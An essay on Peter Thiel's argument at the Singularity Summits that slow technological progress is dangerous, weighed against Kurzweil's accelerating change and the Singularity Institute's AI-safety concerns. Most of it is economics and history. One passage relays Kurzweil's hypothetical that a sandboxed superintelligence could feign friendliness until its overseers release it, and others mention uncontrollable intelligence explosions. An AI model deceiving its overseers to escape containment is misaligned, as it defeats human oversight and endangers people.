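# Peter Thiel's stagnation thesis at the Singularity Summits, and its dispute with accelerating change and AI caution

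## The Singularity Summits and the three views that met there

The Singularity Summit was an annual conference on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. It was organised by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit whose main fear was that such machines would destroy humanity unless somebody first worked out how to make them safe. At the fourth Summit, in New York in October 2009, the investor Peter Thiel, one of the institute's funders, asked the audience which of seven dangers worried them most. He said the one that worried him was that the Singularity would take too long to happen.

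Much of the audience agreed with Thiel. In Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, Ronald Bailey put the show of hands at about 30 per cent for a late Singularity and 5 per cent for robots that kill everyone. A blogger for The New Atlantis also saw 30 per cent for delay, amid laughter and applause, and perhaps 10 per cent for the robots. These are estimates by audience members, and Bailey's seven figures add up to 110 per cent. Notaro, who voted for delay "with all seriousness", writes in *Singularity Summit Coverage* (2009) that Thiel asked which threat was both the greatest and the most likely. Some people may therefore not have voted for the robots simply because robots seemed far off.

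### The institute and its conference

This use of the word "Singularity" comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for whom it meant the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence comes into being and the future stops being predictable by present methods. He compared it to a black hole because human forecasters cannot see past the arrival of minds better than their own, just as an outside observer cannot see past a black hole's edge. Others use the word more loosely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), meant a period of technological change so rapid that it permanently transforms human life. He used roughly those words in the press release for the first Summit, which Yudkowsky (2006) sent to a mailing list under the title *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*.

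Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its declared purpose, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute called a powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for people Friendly AI, and unfriendly AI is the opposite. An unfriendly AI need not hate people to get rid of them. Anna Salamon, a fellow of the institute, explained at the 2009 Summit that a smarter intelligence might do so because rearranging the matter in their bodies would serve its goals better.

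Salamon also argued that nobody could control an intelligence explosion once it had begun. An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which an AI improves AI design and quickly becomes far more capable than people. She compared controlling one to putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb. If she was right, the safety work has to be done before such an AI is built, because there would be no second attempt.

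The institute had not always put things in that order. Its early web pages gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". In 2006 a reader quoted that line in the comments under *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, and asked the institute why it would hasten an event it expected to go wrong. Someone on the institute's side replied that some of the website was four or five years out of date, and that the aim now was to find out whether Friendly AI was viable and to build it if the research showed that it was. In 2007 the institute rewrote its official mission to describe the self-modifying AI it hoped to develop as "safe, stable". Thiel began donating while the institute was changing its mind about speed.

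Thiel also helped to start the Summits. *Singularity Summit*, a history page published by the institute under its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the founders as the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel. The press release for the 2008 meeting, shared in *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* (Fox, 2008), lists Tyler Emerson, then the institute's executive director, instead of the institute. A Stanford University programme hosted the first Summit, a free one-day event in May 2006. Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital, was one of the sponsors, and Thiel and Emerson moderated.

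By 2009, when the Summit left California for the first time, a weekend ticket cost $498. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, a report for Forbes, put attendance at more than 800, while Bailey put it at about 900. In a press release circulated by McCabe (2009) in *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*, the organisers billed the event as a conference on "increasing intelligence and accelerating change". People who came to hear about accelerating change may well have feared delay more than robots, whatever the organisers thought.

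The Summit returned to New York in October 2011. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both spoke again, but the programme now also included doubts about progress, with Thiel speaking on "Back to the future" and the economist Tyler Cowen on "The Great Stagnation". The institute sold the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012 and took its new name the following month.

### Why Thiel paid for it

Thiel's first gift came in the winter of 2005–06, when he matched other people's donations to the institute up to $100,000. He joined its board of advisors in February 2006. Emerson told the Fight Aging! blog that the institute's vision, and especially Yudkowsky's work, had attracted Thiel. In May 2007 Thiel backed a second matching drive, for $400,000. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described the drive's purpose as a research programme on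 "safe, stable self-improving systems", so Thiel almost certainly understood what he was funding.

His support continued until 2015. MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000, the largest sum among its past donors. That figure may not include gifts Thiel made in his own name. It was a lot of money for the institute but much less so for Thiel, who in 2006 alone pledged $3.5 million in matching funds to the Methuselah Foundation for research against ageing.

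Thiel explained his giving to Bailey between sessions of the 2007 Summit, in an interview that Reason published the next year as *'Technology Is at the Center'*. His rule was to give to worthwhile causes that no market pays for. Their benefits are spread thinly over all of humanity while their costs fall on a few, and results may be 20 to 40 years away. Companies cannot wait that long, and governments and universities avoid work that looks unconventional. Both the institute and life extension fit the rule.

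This is a case for funding neglected long-term research of any kind, and it has little to do with danger. Thiel came closest to raising the subject when he said it was good to make sure "the technology arc is positive rather than negative". Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has given almost the same total, $1,631,447 on MIRI's list, for a quite different reason. In MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), he wrote that machines would replace humans as the most intelligent species this century, and that "we have only one shot at getting the transition right".

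When Bailey raised the dangers of new technology, Thiel argued for developing it faster. Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had called on researchers to give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they were too dangerous. Thiel accepted that they were dangerous but thought that giving them up would bring about the future Joy feared. He argued that unscrupulous people would carry on if scrupulous people stopped, and that only a totalitarian world state could make everyone stop at once. He thought free countries would probably develop these technologies in a more benign way, so they should "hit the accelerator really hard".

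The argument works only if the builders' character decides how the technology turns out. That leaves the institute's concern unanswered, because Salamon's warning applies to well-meaning builders as much as to anyone.

This argument also differs from the one Thiel made in New York two years later. In 2007 he did not think that technology in general had slowed down. He told Bailey that several technologies, mainly in computing and biotechnology, were "accelerating very quickly", and complained that regulation was holding them back. In a San Francisco Chronicle interview that same month, he told Abate (2007, *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*) that people now underestimated AI.

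Even then, Thiel had doubts about the Singularity, which he called a possibility that nobody could put a number on. He added that hopes for AI might be set back by centuries if chips stopped following Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. But the interview does not include his stagnation thesis, the claim that progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. He was presenting that thesis by October 2009, after the financial crisis.

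### Three schools of thought

People at the Summits disagreed about what the Singularity was. This annoyed Yudkowsky, who sorted them into three schools in a talk at the 2007 Summit and in an essay that same month. The essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007), gives each school a core claim and a bolder, "strong" claim.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, is that people misjudge the future because they expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, whereas advances in technology speed up further advances. The strong claim is that this growth follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict when future inventions will arrive. In the 2006 press release, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse as convincingly as a person.

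The event horizon view comes from Vinge. It holds that every invention so far has come from a human brain, and that once technology can improve on that brain, through AI or by joining brains to computers, the future becomes different in kind. The strong version claims that nobody can predict anything about that future. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. To know where it will move, you would have to play chess at its level.

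Yudkowsky belonged to the intelligence explosion school, whose central idea he traces to the mathematician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can in turn produce better intelligence, each gain helps bring about the next. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

If each improvement leads to *k* others, a single improvement yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in total, so the outcome depends on whether *k* is above one. If *k* is 0.9, the total stays below ten and the improvements eventually stop. When *k* is above one, the total grows until it meets some physical limit, and it grows at the speed of transistors, which are far faster than human thought.

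The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge because it forecasts a world that is supposed to be unpredictable. It also contradicts Good, because minds that run at transistor speed would not keep to a curve set by human engineers. The event horizon is also hard to reconcile with the institute's own programme, though Yudkowsky's essay does not make this point. The institute hoped to choose an AI's goals in advance and have them hold after the Singularity, which is hopeless if what follows is absolutely unpredictable.

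Thiel borrowed from two of these schools when Bailey asked him to define the Singularity. He said that change accelerates until it breaks "the fabric of how we would extrapolate it to the future". But his views don't fit any of the schools. By 2009 he denied the core claim of Kurzweil's school, that technology as a whole was accelerating. He was also worried about the years before the Singularity, while Vinge's thesis concerns what people can know about the world after it.

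Thiel had less reason to dispute the idea of an intelligence explosion, because it is a conditional claim with no date attached. Someone can accept that a machine able to improve itself would rapidly become more capable, and still fear that nobody will build one for a century. The institute saw the explosion as a danger to prepare for, while Thiel hoped for what he called "the good singularity" and thought rich countries needed it to keep their economies growing.

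### How fast, and which mistake is worse

Thiel later complained that both hopeful and fearful people take acceleration for granted. In a talk at the COSM technology conference, transcribed in Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel at COSM* (2021), he paired Kurzweil's utopia, where you need only "sit back, eat some popcorn", with Hollywood's dystopias. He had a point, but it concerns how fast technology is moving, which is a question of fact. Whether it would be worse for powerful AI to arrive too late or too soon is a separate judgement of risk, which figures on wages or computer chips can inform but not settle.

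The Summits had already seen an argument purely about speed. In 2007, Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, objected that world output had grown at 1.6 per cent a year over the past century, with no sign of acceleration (Bailey 2007, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*). Kurzweil replied that he was talking mostly about information technology, and that output figures miss how much better products have become. Either man could have been right without AI being any safer or more dangerous as a result.

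A person can therefore combine any answer about speed with any answer about risk. Someone might agree with Thiel that progress has stalled and welcome the stall because it gives safety researchers more time. Someone else might accept Kurzweil's curves and still find the predicted progress too slow, since people who die before the new medicine arrives gain nothing from it. The institute's position depended very little on the general pace of technology, because it required only that somebody would eventually build a machine able to improve itself.

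The camps also overlapped. Kurzweil joined the institute's board of directors in 2007, according to Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*. On the day of Thiel's 2009 talk, Kurzweil called unfriendly AI the biggest threat to humanity because of its intelligence, as Notaro recorded. His remedy was friendly AI and a merger of people and machines.

Kurzweil also made one of the weekend's sharper arguments for caution. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested starting a self-improving AI inside a sealed computing environment and letting it out only if it was nice. Kurzweil answered that no such seal would hold, because people would have to look inside to check on the AI. It would then become aware of them and, being far cleverer, could pretend to be friendly until they released it.

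Thiel and Yudkowsky shared a panel that afternoon. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel said that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board with it and "save the world". Yudkowsky said that after he realised there was a problem, it had never occurred to him not to. In a September 2025 talk, however, Thiel described the Antichrist of this century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to recordings quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

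## Why Thiel thought slow progress was dangerous

At the 2007 Summit in San Francisco, Thiel spoke as an investor and saw only two possible futures: the Singularity would bring "the biggest boom ever", or it would probably "blow up the whole world". He spent little time on the second because nobody can invest in it. *Peter Thiel Explains How to Invest in the Singularity* (2007), a press report on the talk, describes his example of someone hiding gold in a forgotten corner of the planet. The gold would be useless after the world ended because there would be nothing left to buy, and a human or a robot would probably have taken it anyway. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017), which draws on a surviving video, quotes him joking that even a correct prophet of doom would "not make a lot of money".

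Thiel therefore argued that an investor who takes the Singularity seriously has to bet on it turning out well. He expected a single company or team to end up worth more than everything else put together, so the best investments were the most aggressive bets on that winner. He thought investors had been making such bets for 30 years without quite knowing it. In the 1980s they bet on Japan, which was promoting a "fifth generation" of AI computers, and in the 1990s they bet on Silicon Valley. Those bets failed, and Thiel expected most later ones to fail too, but he believed at least one would succeed unless the world was going to end.

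This is reasonable advice about money, which is only useful in futures where there is something to buy, but it does not show how likely ruin is. The people who decide whether to build the AI have to consider ruin, even though an investor can ignore outcomes in which nobody gets paid. Thiel had also left out the possibility that neither the boom nor the ruin would come, which was the outcome he talked about two years later, after the financial crash.

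### A third outcome

Nobody seems to have published a transcript of Thiel's 2009 or 2011 talk, so accounts of what he said rely on notes by reporters and bloggers and on surviving recordings. The New Atlantis announced in November 2009 that video of most of that year's talks, including Thiel's, was online. Thiel Talks (2021), an audio archive, lists the 2011 talk.

Thiel opened his 2009 talk by asking the audience for a show of hands on what they feared most. Slow progress and runaway biotechnology tied for first, with about 30 per cent each, as both The New Atlantis and Reason estimated. The other choices were killer robots, a nuclear war in the Middle East, a totalitarian world state, global warming and tiny self-copying machines that eat all living matter. The two publications' estimates for these less popular fears differ by up to a factor of two.

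That is decent evidence that many people in the room took delay seriously, but of little else, because Thiel wrote the list and put it to an audience of enthusiasts.

### Credit as a bet on technology

In his talk, "Macroeconomics and Singularity", Thiel began his argument that slow progress was dangerous with debt. All credit, he said, involves a claim on the future. A bank lends because past economic growth leads it to expect that the borrower will have more money later. While everything keeps growing, borrowers can pay. In Myers's account of the talk, a severe credit crisis means that "we were wrong about future growth".

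Suppose a country takes on mortgages, pensions and government debt expecting incomes to grow by 3 per cent a year for 20 years. An income of 100 should then reach 181. If growth is only 1 per cent, it reaches 122, about a third less than expected. Promised payments of 54 would take 44 per cent of that income, rather than the 30 per cent planned.

The shortfall builds up slowly, however, and is only 2 per cent after one year. Disappointing growth therefore does not by itself explain a sudden crash like that of 2008, but a sudden change in expectations might. In the standard formula, an asset that pays 1 next year, with payments that then grow at a rate *g* for ever, is worth 1/(*r* − *g*), where *r* is the return investors demand. If *r* is 5 per cent, the asset is worth 50 to investors who expect 3 per cent growth and 25 to investors who expect 1 per cent. Prices could halve in the week that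 investors lowered their forecast from 3 to 1 per cent, even if technology had not changed.

Thiel's next premise was that growth in rich countries depends on new technology. Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, describes the reasoning that forecasts of national output assume rising productivity, which assumes continued innovation, and that innovation may not continue. Few economists would dispute the premise as a claim about the long run. The richest countries need new technology because they have nobody left to copy, whereas a poor country can grow for decades by adopting what richer countries already use.

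The third premise was that technology had fallen short of people's expectations. Thiel said that several decades ago, Americans expected to become so rich and work so little that they would be bored. Instead, he said, real wages had been flat since 1973 (a figure that leaves out health insurance and other benefits). He concluded that the 2008 crisis was fundamentally about technology and only superficially about housing or credit. In an interview quoted by the economics blog Econlib (2011), he said that credit crises happen when technology advances less than people had counted on.

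One of the blog's readers suggested that Thiel might have cause and effect the wrong way round. Venture capital funds had a lot of money they had to spend, so the credit boom may have produced the optimism about technology. The same reader doubted that better forecasts would have prevented the bubble, because the money would probably have gone into property instead. Another reader said there had been at least one boom and bust in every decade for 300 years. If that is even roughly right, crashes were common in the periods of rapid invention that Thiel misses, so they can happen without slow technological progress.

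These objections seriously weaken Thiel's explanation of 2008. They weaken his general warning much less, since slow growth makes a debt harder to repay whatever led people to borrow. Thiel sometimes gave only the warning. In a January 2010 Wired interview, quoted in Biostasis' *Peter Thiel*, he said that people had been living through "a unique period of accelerating technological progress" and that it was "not automatic" that this would continue. This worry assumes only that acceleration might stop, while his explanation of 2008 assumes that it had already stopped.

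### Does stability need a Singularity?

Thiel concluded from these premises that global stability depends on a "good Singularity", which he called the most important issue facing the world. According to Reason, he warned that without rapid growth, Americans might have to save 40 per cent of their incomes and retire at 80.

The blogger for The New Atlantis mocked this reasoning by joking that he had once argued at a poker table that his pair of threes should beat a flush because he had already set aside his winnings for next month's rent. Needing growth does not make it come, but Thiel was describing what would happen without growth, not predicting it. He did pass over the ways a country can adjust to slower growth, such as borrowing less, saving more and putting off retirement. Saving 40 per cent and working until 80 would be grim, but it would not be the collapse of society.

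Thiel had a reason to doubt that the adjustment would be so orderly. Notaro noted that he told the audience that capitalism in crisis turns into totalitarianism, not freedom. Much of his case depends on this political claim, but no account of the 2009 talk records an argument for it.

Faster growth would also not obviously require a Singularity in the sense of a machine more intelligent than any human. Getting from 1 per cent growth back to 3 per cent would take better power stations, medicines and factories. Thiel seems to have been using "Singularity" loosely, to mean very rapid technological change. The New Atlantis reported that on an investors' panel later that day he said it was a good time to invest in biotechnology, but did not seem enthusiastic when a questioner asked why nobody had mentioned AI. In 2007 he had recommended making the most aggressive bets on the Singularity available.

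The New Atlantis blogger then asked Thiel what happens when growth reaches its limits. Thiel said there might be another collapse like that of the previous two years. When the blogger asked again whether growth had limits, Thiel said people would have to deal with further problems when they came. The blogger thought afterwards that he should have asked why speeding up innovation matters so much if collapse is coming anyway.

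One possible answer is that a later collapse would hit a richer society, with more to fall back on. A reader of the blog added that a more advanced civilisation could deflect a giant meteor or stop a pandemic. But the blogger replied, fairly, that Thiel had been talking about a collapse caused by debt. If people borrow against the growth they expect, faster growth leads to larger debts, and the eventual disappointment may be larger too.

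Thiel also told the audience that there would be no more bubbles for 20 years, because people had become too wary, and that the economy would either boom continuously or stay bust. Yet in 2007 he had expected ever larger booms and busts. And in January 2010, three months after the New York talk, he said that markets were back in "a zone of irrational exuberance", possibly a worse one than in 1999, because this time there was "no story about the future". Khan (2010), in *Peter Thiel thinks we're in irrational exuberance, crazy edition*, noticed the contradiction and wondered whether he had misremembered the forecast, but the New Atlantis's notes, written during the talk, confirm that Thiel made it.

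By the autumn of 2011 Thiel saw few bubbles apart from higher education, he told McCullagh (2011) in the interview *Talking tech with Peter Thiel, investor and philanthropist (Q&A)*. None of this refutes the credit argument, which does not depend on the forecast. But in both 2007 and 2009 Thiel treated financial markets as evidence about technology, and his readings of the markets changed too often to be strong evidence.

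### Inventing and copying

Asked in 2009 who should pay for faster innovation, Thiel said that the government was not nearly focused enough on science and technology, and that it had no role in innovation, which left private individuals. His talk at the October 2011 Summit, "Back to the Future", presented them as heroes and dealt much more with culture and personal initiative than with statistics. In the fullest account of the talk, The Street's *Society Turned Against Tech, Thiel Says* (2011), he argues that society has become hostile to technology and uncomfortable imagining the distant future.

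Thiel based the talk on a distinction between technology, which means doing something new, and globalisation, which means spreading what already works to other places. He has since called these vertical and horizontal progress. Going from a typewriter to a word processor is vertical progress, and going from one typewriter to a hundred is horizontal. He thought people had become preoccupied with the horizontal kind, above all with the rise of China. He considered the phrase "developed world" anti-technological because it implies that rich countries have finished developing.

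Thiel feared that a world that copied without inventing would end up fighting over resources. The world's demand for oil, for example, is the number of people, times what each person consumes, times the oil needed for each unit of consumption. When China grows more like the United States, consumption per person rises. Unless the oil needed for each unit falls, demand rises in step and somebody has to go without. In his interview with McCullagh, Thiel saw signs of this in commodity prices. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had lost a bet that several metals would become more expensive during the 1980s, but Thiel thought Ehrlich would probably have been winning such bets since about 1985.

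Copying and inventing overlap more than this suggests. A country that replaces its old coal plants with an efficient design from abroad is copying, but it burns less coal for the same electricity. High prices also give people a reason to invent substitutes. So resource conflict is a risk of horizontal progress, but Thiel gave no reason to think it inevitable.

Most of his evidence that society had turned against technology came from popular culture. When someone in the audience brought up Apple's success, Thiel answered that the iPad hides its technology and feels like magic, which suits the times. The Street quotes him as saying that it fits a society "distrustful of technology". Technoverse Blog's *What You Missed at Singularity Summit 2011* instead has him describing a society "which is actually not that technological". Only The Street's version amounts to hostility. People can be delighted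 with a device without caring how it works, and the iPad's sales suggest that they were.

Thiel's other example was *Star Trek*. In the original 1960s series, Spock wanted to be less human and more logical, while the android Data, in the series that followed in the 1980s, wanted to be more human. Thiel took this as a sign of a wider cultural retreat from science. He also said his parents had worried that press reports of his support for research on ageing were embarrassing.

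Virginia Postrel challenged this picture of the past in Bloomberg View's *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* (2014), a column about Thiel's later book, *Zero to One*. By her count, at least nine episodes of the original *Star Trek* were about threatening or out-of-control computers. Americans in the 1960s feared that automation would destroy their jobs. A majority thought the Apollo programme was worth its cost only in July 1969, the month of the moon landing. In 1967 the management writer Peter Drucker was already complaining that economic development had "gone sterile" since 1913.

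Postrel agreed with Thiel that something had gone wrong and that political barriers had made it harder to innovate in physical technology than in computing, but she disagreed with him about the cause. She argued that people in the mid-twentieth century believed in the future because they remembered epidemics and crowded tenements and could see that life had improved. When they stopped regarding motorways, pesticides and new suburbs as improvements, they stopped believing in progress. If she is right, people will become optimistic again when they see changes they like, and inspiring visions of the future will not do much good.

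A few weeks before the Summit, Thiel told McCullagh that he tried to avoid asking why progress had slowed. The right would blame environmentalism, the left would blame Reagan and finance, and nobody would ask whether it had slowed. He still offered a cultural explanation at the Summit, perhaps because he didn't need to persuade that audience that progress had slowed.

It also allowed him to end with something his audience could do. He told them that they would bring about the necessary innovation and urged them to start companies, but only to solve a hard problem, never for the sake of being an entrepreneur. His test was whether a company could explain why its twentieth employee would join. The first few employees get credit as founders and the hundredth joins a business that already works, but the twentieth needs an unusually good reason. He said SpaceX had one because no other group was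 working on getting people to Mars.

Thiel used the same title for a lecture at Harvard four years later. According to the abstract, published by the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard (2015), public debate swings between worries about smartphones and nightmares about AI replacing humanity, and neglects whether people will "create enough new technology to sustain our society" in the next 20 years. This is the worry of 2009 without the Singularity. Leaving out the Singularity makes the argument stronger, since ordinary inventions would be enough to address the worry.

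### Politics without growth

In 2009, Thiel asserted without argument that economic failure leads to political disaster. He gave the claim more support in a 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, saying that many problems get worse once a society becomes zero-sum, so that one person can gain only at another's expense.

A slowly growing economy can feel zero-sum even though it isn't. Suppose two groups each have half of a country's income, and one raises its income by 3 per cent. If the whole economy grows by 3 per cent, the other group can gain 3 per cent too, but if it grows by only 1 per cent, the other group must lose 1 per cent. Both groups then have good reason to fight over taxes, wages and public spending.

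The interviewer objected that older theories predicted the opposite. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that innovation would undermine capitalism, because it destroys existing firms and jobs and gives the losers a reason to band together. On that view, stagnation should be calming. Thiel did not really answer this. He turned instead to the related hope that a stagnant world would at least be more equal, which he associates with *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 book in favour of slowing down. He called that hope "spectacularly wrong", saying that inequality in the United States rose only a little between 1945 and 1968 and much more in the slow decades since.

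That is a fair reply to anyone who expected stagnation to bring equality, but it does not show that stagnation caused the inequality. Thiel said only that the two "at least correlated". Computing, the one field that kept advancing, may have widened the gap by raising the pay of educated workers. Rapid progress does not guarantee peace either. In the same interview, Thiel traces the modern fear of science to the First World War and the atomic bomb, both of which came during the era of fast progress that he admires.

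His most convincing example is inherited wealth. Inheritance matters less in a fast-growing economy, where most of the wealth people will own has yet to be created, but in a stagnant one it becomes one of the few ways to get rich. If stagnation continues, Thiel expects inheritance to be the most important measure of economic success for people now in their teens and twenties, and he expects this to cause resentment.

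Thiel doubts that stagnation can last, because budget deficits and student debt both depend on a lot of future growth. He made a similar argument about credit in general in 2009. But he thinks many voters will choose stagnation in the meantime, since politicians can offer it to them as "peace and safety".

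## Has progress stalled or accelerated?

Kurzweil and Thiel mostly measured different things. Kurzweil tracked how much computing a dollar buys, which has grown exponentially for more than a century. Thiel looked at pay, travel, energy and medicine, most of which have improved more slowly since about 1970 than they did before. Both can be right about their own evidence, but they disagree over whether computing will transform everything else. By the end of 2026 AI had advanced enormously, with little visible effect on the productivity figures.

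### Kurzweil's curves

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that technologies, above all information technologies, improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes two feedback loops. In the first, engineers use today's computers to design better ones. In the second, people spend more on improving computers as they become better value, which raises the growth rate itself.

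Every method of making computers faster eventually reaches its limit, and Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors to do so by 2019. He argued that another method, or "paradigm", takes over each time, as had already happened in the progression from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

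The exponential growth has continued, but the doubling time has not kept shrinking. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI studied 470 graphics chips, the kind that now run most AI, released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. That is a 64-fold gain over 15 years, whereas doubling every year would have produced a gain of nearly 33,000-fold. Better software adds to the hardware gains, but the hardware evidence alone supports a weaker law than Kurzweil's.

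Kurzweil also made a much broader claim in 2001, that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. If the first decade brings 20 years' worth of progress at the 2001 rate, the second 40 and the third 80, then 25 years bring a century's worth. Those 25 years are now up. Output per hour of work is a crude measure of progress, but it has grown by far less than a century's worth. At 2 per cent a year, it would grow about sevenfold in a century. From the end of 2007 to the middle of 2026, it rose by about 37 per cent at American businesses outside farming, going by the growth rates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Kurzweil could answer, as he answered Norvig, that output figures miss improvements in quality, but they would have to miss nearly all of the progress he claimed.

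In his 2009 Summit talk on his critics, Kurzweil listed things computers now did that people had once said they never could. He added that people stop being impressed by an invention once they understand it. The blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) thought this a fair point but complained that Kurzweil was answering only the easiest critics. Neither of Kurzweil's points counters Thiel's thesis, because Thiel never doubted that computers were getting better.

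Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a harder objection in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that getting the software requires understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. He thought such a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because it would take a massive acceleration in science. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, so there is less to understand than Allen thought. That doesn't quite follow, since a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand.

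Both of them put too much weight on brain science. The AI systems of the 2020s came from training large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data, and their builders didn't need a detailed account of the brain.

### Thiel's list of disappointments

Thiel set out the stagnation thesis most fully in "The End of the Future", published in National Review in October 2011. He began with the speed of travel, in passages quoted in *Whither Hence?* (Pollack, 2011). Travel had become faster for centuries, from sailing ships to railways to jets, until Concorde retired in 2003. He blamed the cost of fuel, which he attributed to a failure to find better energy sources. Oil in 2011 cost more in real terms than in the crisis of 1979–80, and nuclear power had never become "too cheap to meter". Computers were the great exception. Thiel guessed that the gains from computing and the losses from energy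 had roughly cancelled out, leaving wages where they had been in 1973.

Thiel was right about top speed, as no airline has carried passengers faster than sound since Concorde. But Concorde carried only a small number of rich people. Ordinary flights became much cheaper and safer over the same decades, which probably mattered more to most travellers.

His energy forecast has proved less accurate. He thought that dirty coal might replace expensive oil because wind and solar cost too much. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. This is the clearest case since his essay of rapid progress in what Thiel calls "atoms", or physical technology. But Americans still depend on oil, and *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) still lists soaring fuel prices among consumers'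 worries.

Thiel told The Harvard Salient in 2026 that regulators had approved basically no nuclear reactor designs in almost 50 years. Regulators have approved several, including the AP1000, which now runs at a plant in Georgia. But American utilities have built very few of them, so he is right that nuclear power stalled.

In medicine, Thiel said that life expectancy was rising more slowly than it had earlier in the twentieth century. American life expectancy at birth rose from 70.8 years in 1970 to 76.8 in 2000, or two years per decade, and then to 78.4 in 2023, or 0.7 years per decade. Drug overdoses, obesity and Covid account for much of the slowdown, so the slowdown is a poor measure of medical invention. It still counts against Kurzweil's 2011 prediction that people would be able to stop and reverse disease and ageing within one to two decades, the first of which has passed.

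Thiel's oddest evidence comes from the Forbes list of the very rich. Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* quotes a talk in which Thiel counted 92 people worth at least $10 billion in 2012. Eleven had made their money in technology, all in computing, and 25 in natural resources. He took the resource fortunes as a sign of failed innovation, because people pay far more for a commodity when it is scarce. The argument is clever but weak, because fortunes depend on who owns things and how much competition the owners face, and most of the value of a good invention goes to its users.

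### A fast sector in a slow economy

Both men could be right. Suppose computing makes up 5 per cent of the economy and grows by 40 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 0.5 per cent. Total growth is then 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 per cent. That national figure looks ordinary, even though people who work in computing see rapid change and people elsewhere see almost none.

What happens next depends on prices. If the quantity of computing rises by 40 per cent a year while its price falls by 35 per cent, spending on it drops by 9 per cent (1.4 × 0.65 = 0.91), and computing becomes a smaller part of the economy even as it improves. Once its share has shrunk to 2 per cent, the same two growth rates give overall growth of only 1.3 per cent. If the price falls by only 20 per cent a year, spending rises by 12 per cent instead. With other prices steady, computing would then make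 up half the economy in about 27 years, and total growth would pass 20 per cent.

Kurzweil predicted that information and software would dominate most of the economy within a couple of decades, according to the abstract of one of his talks in The Kurzweil Library's *The Singularity Summit* (2011).

Computing could also raise growth by making other sectors more productive. If the slow 95 per cent of the economy grew by 2.5 per cent instead of 0.5, total growth would be 4.4 per cent. The two extra points would add almost as much to total growth as the whole computing sector does. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Peter Thiel warns of upcoming and current* raised this possibility at the time, picking out Thiel's contrast between fast computing and slow progress elsewhere as the key sentence of the essay. The commenter thought the issue was how far information technology could speed up the other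 sciences.

The economist William Nordhaus turned this into a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in 2021. In his model, growth can explode if cheap information can substitute for ordinary goods and labour. If it can't, slow-growing sectors limit overall growth. An approaching singularity should therefore show up as faster productivity growth, a rising share of computing in the economy, and a rising share of income going to owners of capital rather than workers. Most of his tests did not find these signs, and he concluded that the Singularity was not near. But his data end before the current AI boom.

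### Pay, hours and output

Thiel admitted that nobody can directly compare progress across hundreds of specialised fields, so he used economic figures as clues. In a passage quoted by Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, he reasoned that real progress should make people richer, so if people have not become richer, there has perhaps been little progress. The argument works only if the gains from technology reach the people whose incomes he looks at. He allowed that other factors might offset those gains.

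Thiel was roughly right about typical pay. After the 2009 talk, a reader of The New Atlantis objected that pay had risen dramatically if benefits were counted as well as wages. But Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, calculated in 2015 that the median American worker's hourly compensation, including benefits, had risen only 8.7 per cent in real terms since 1973.

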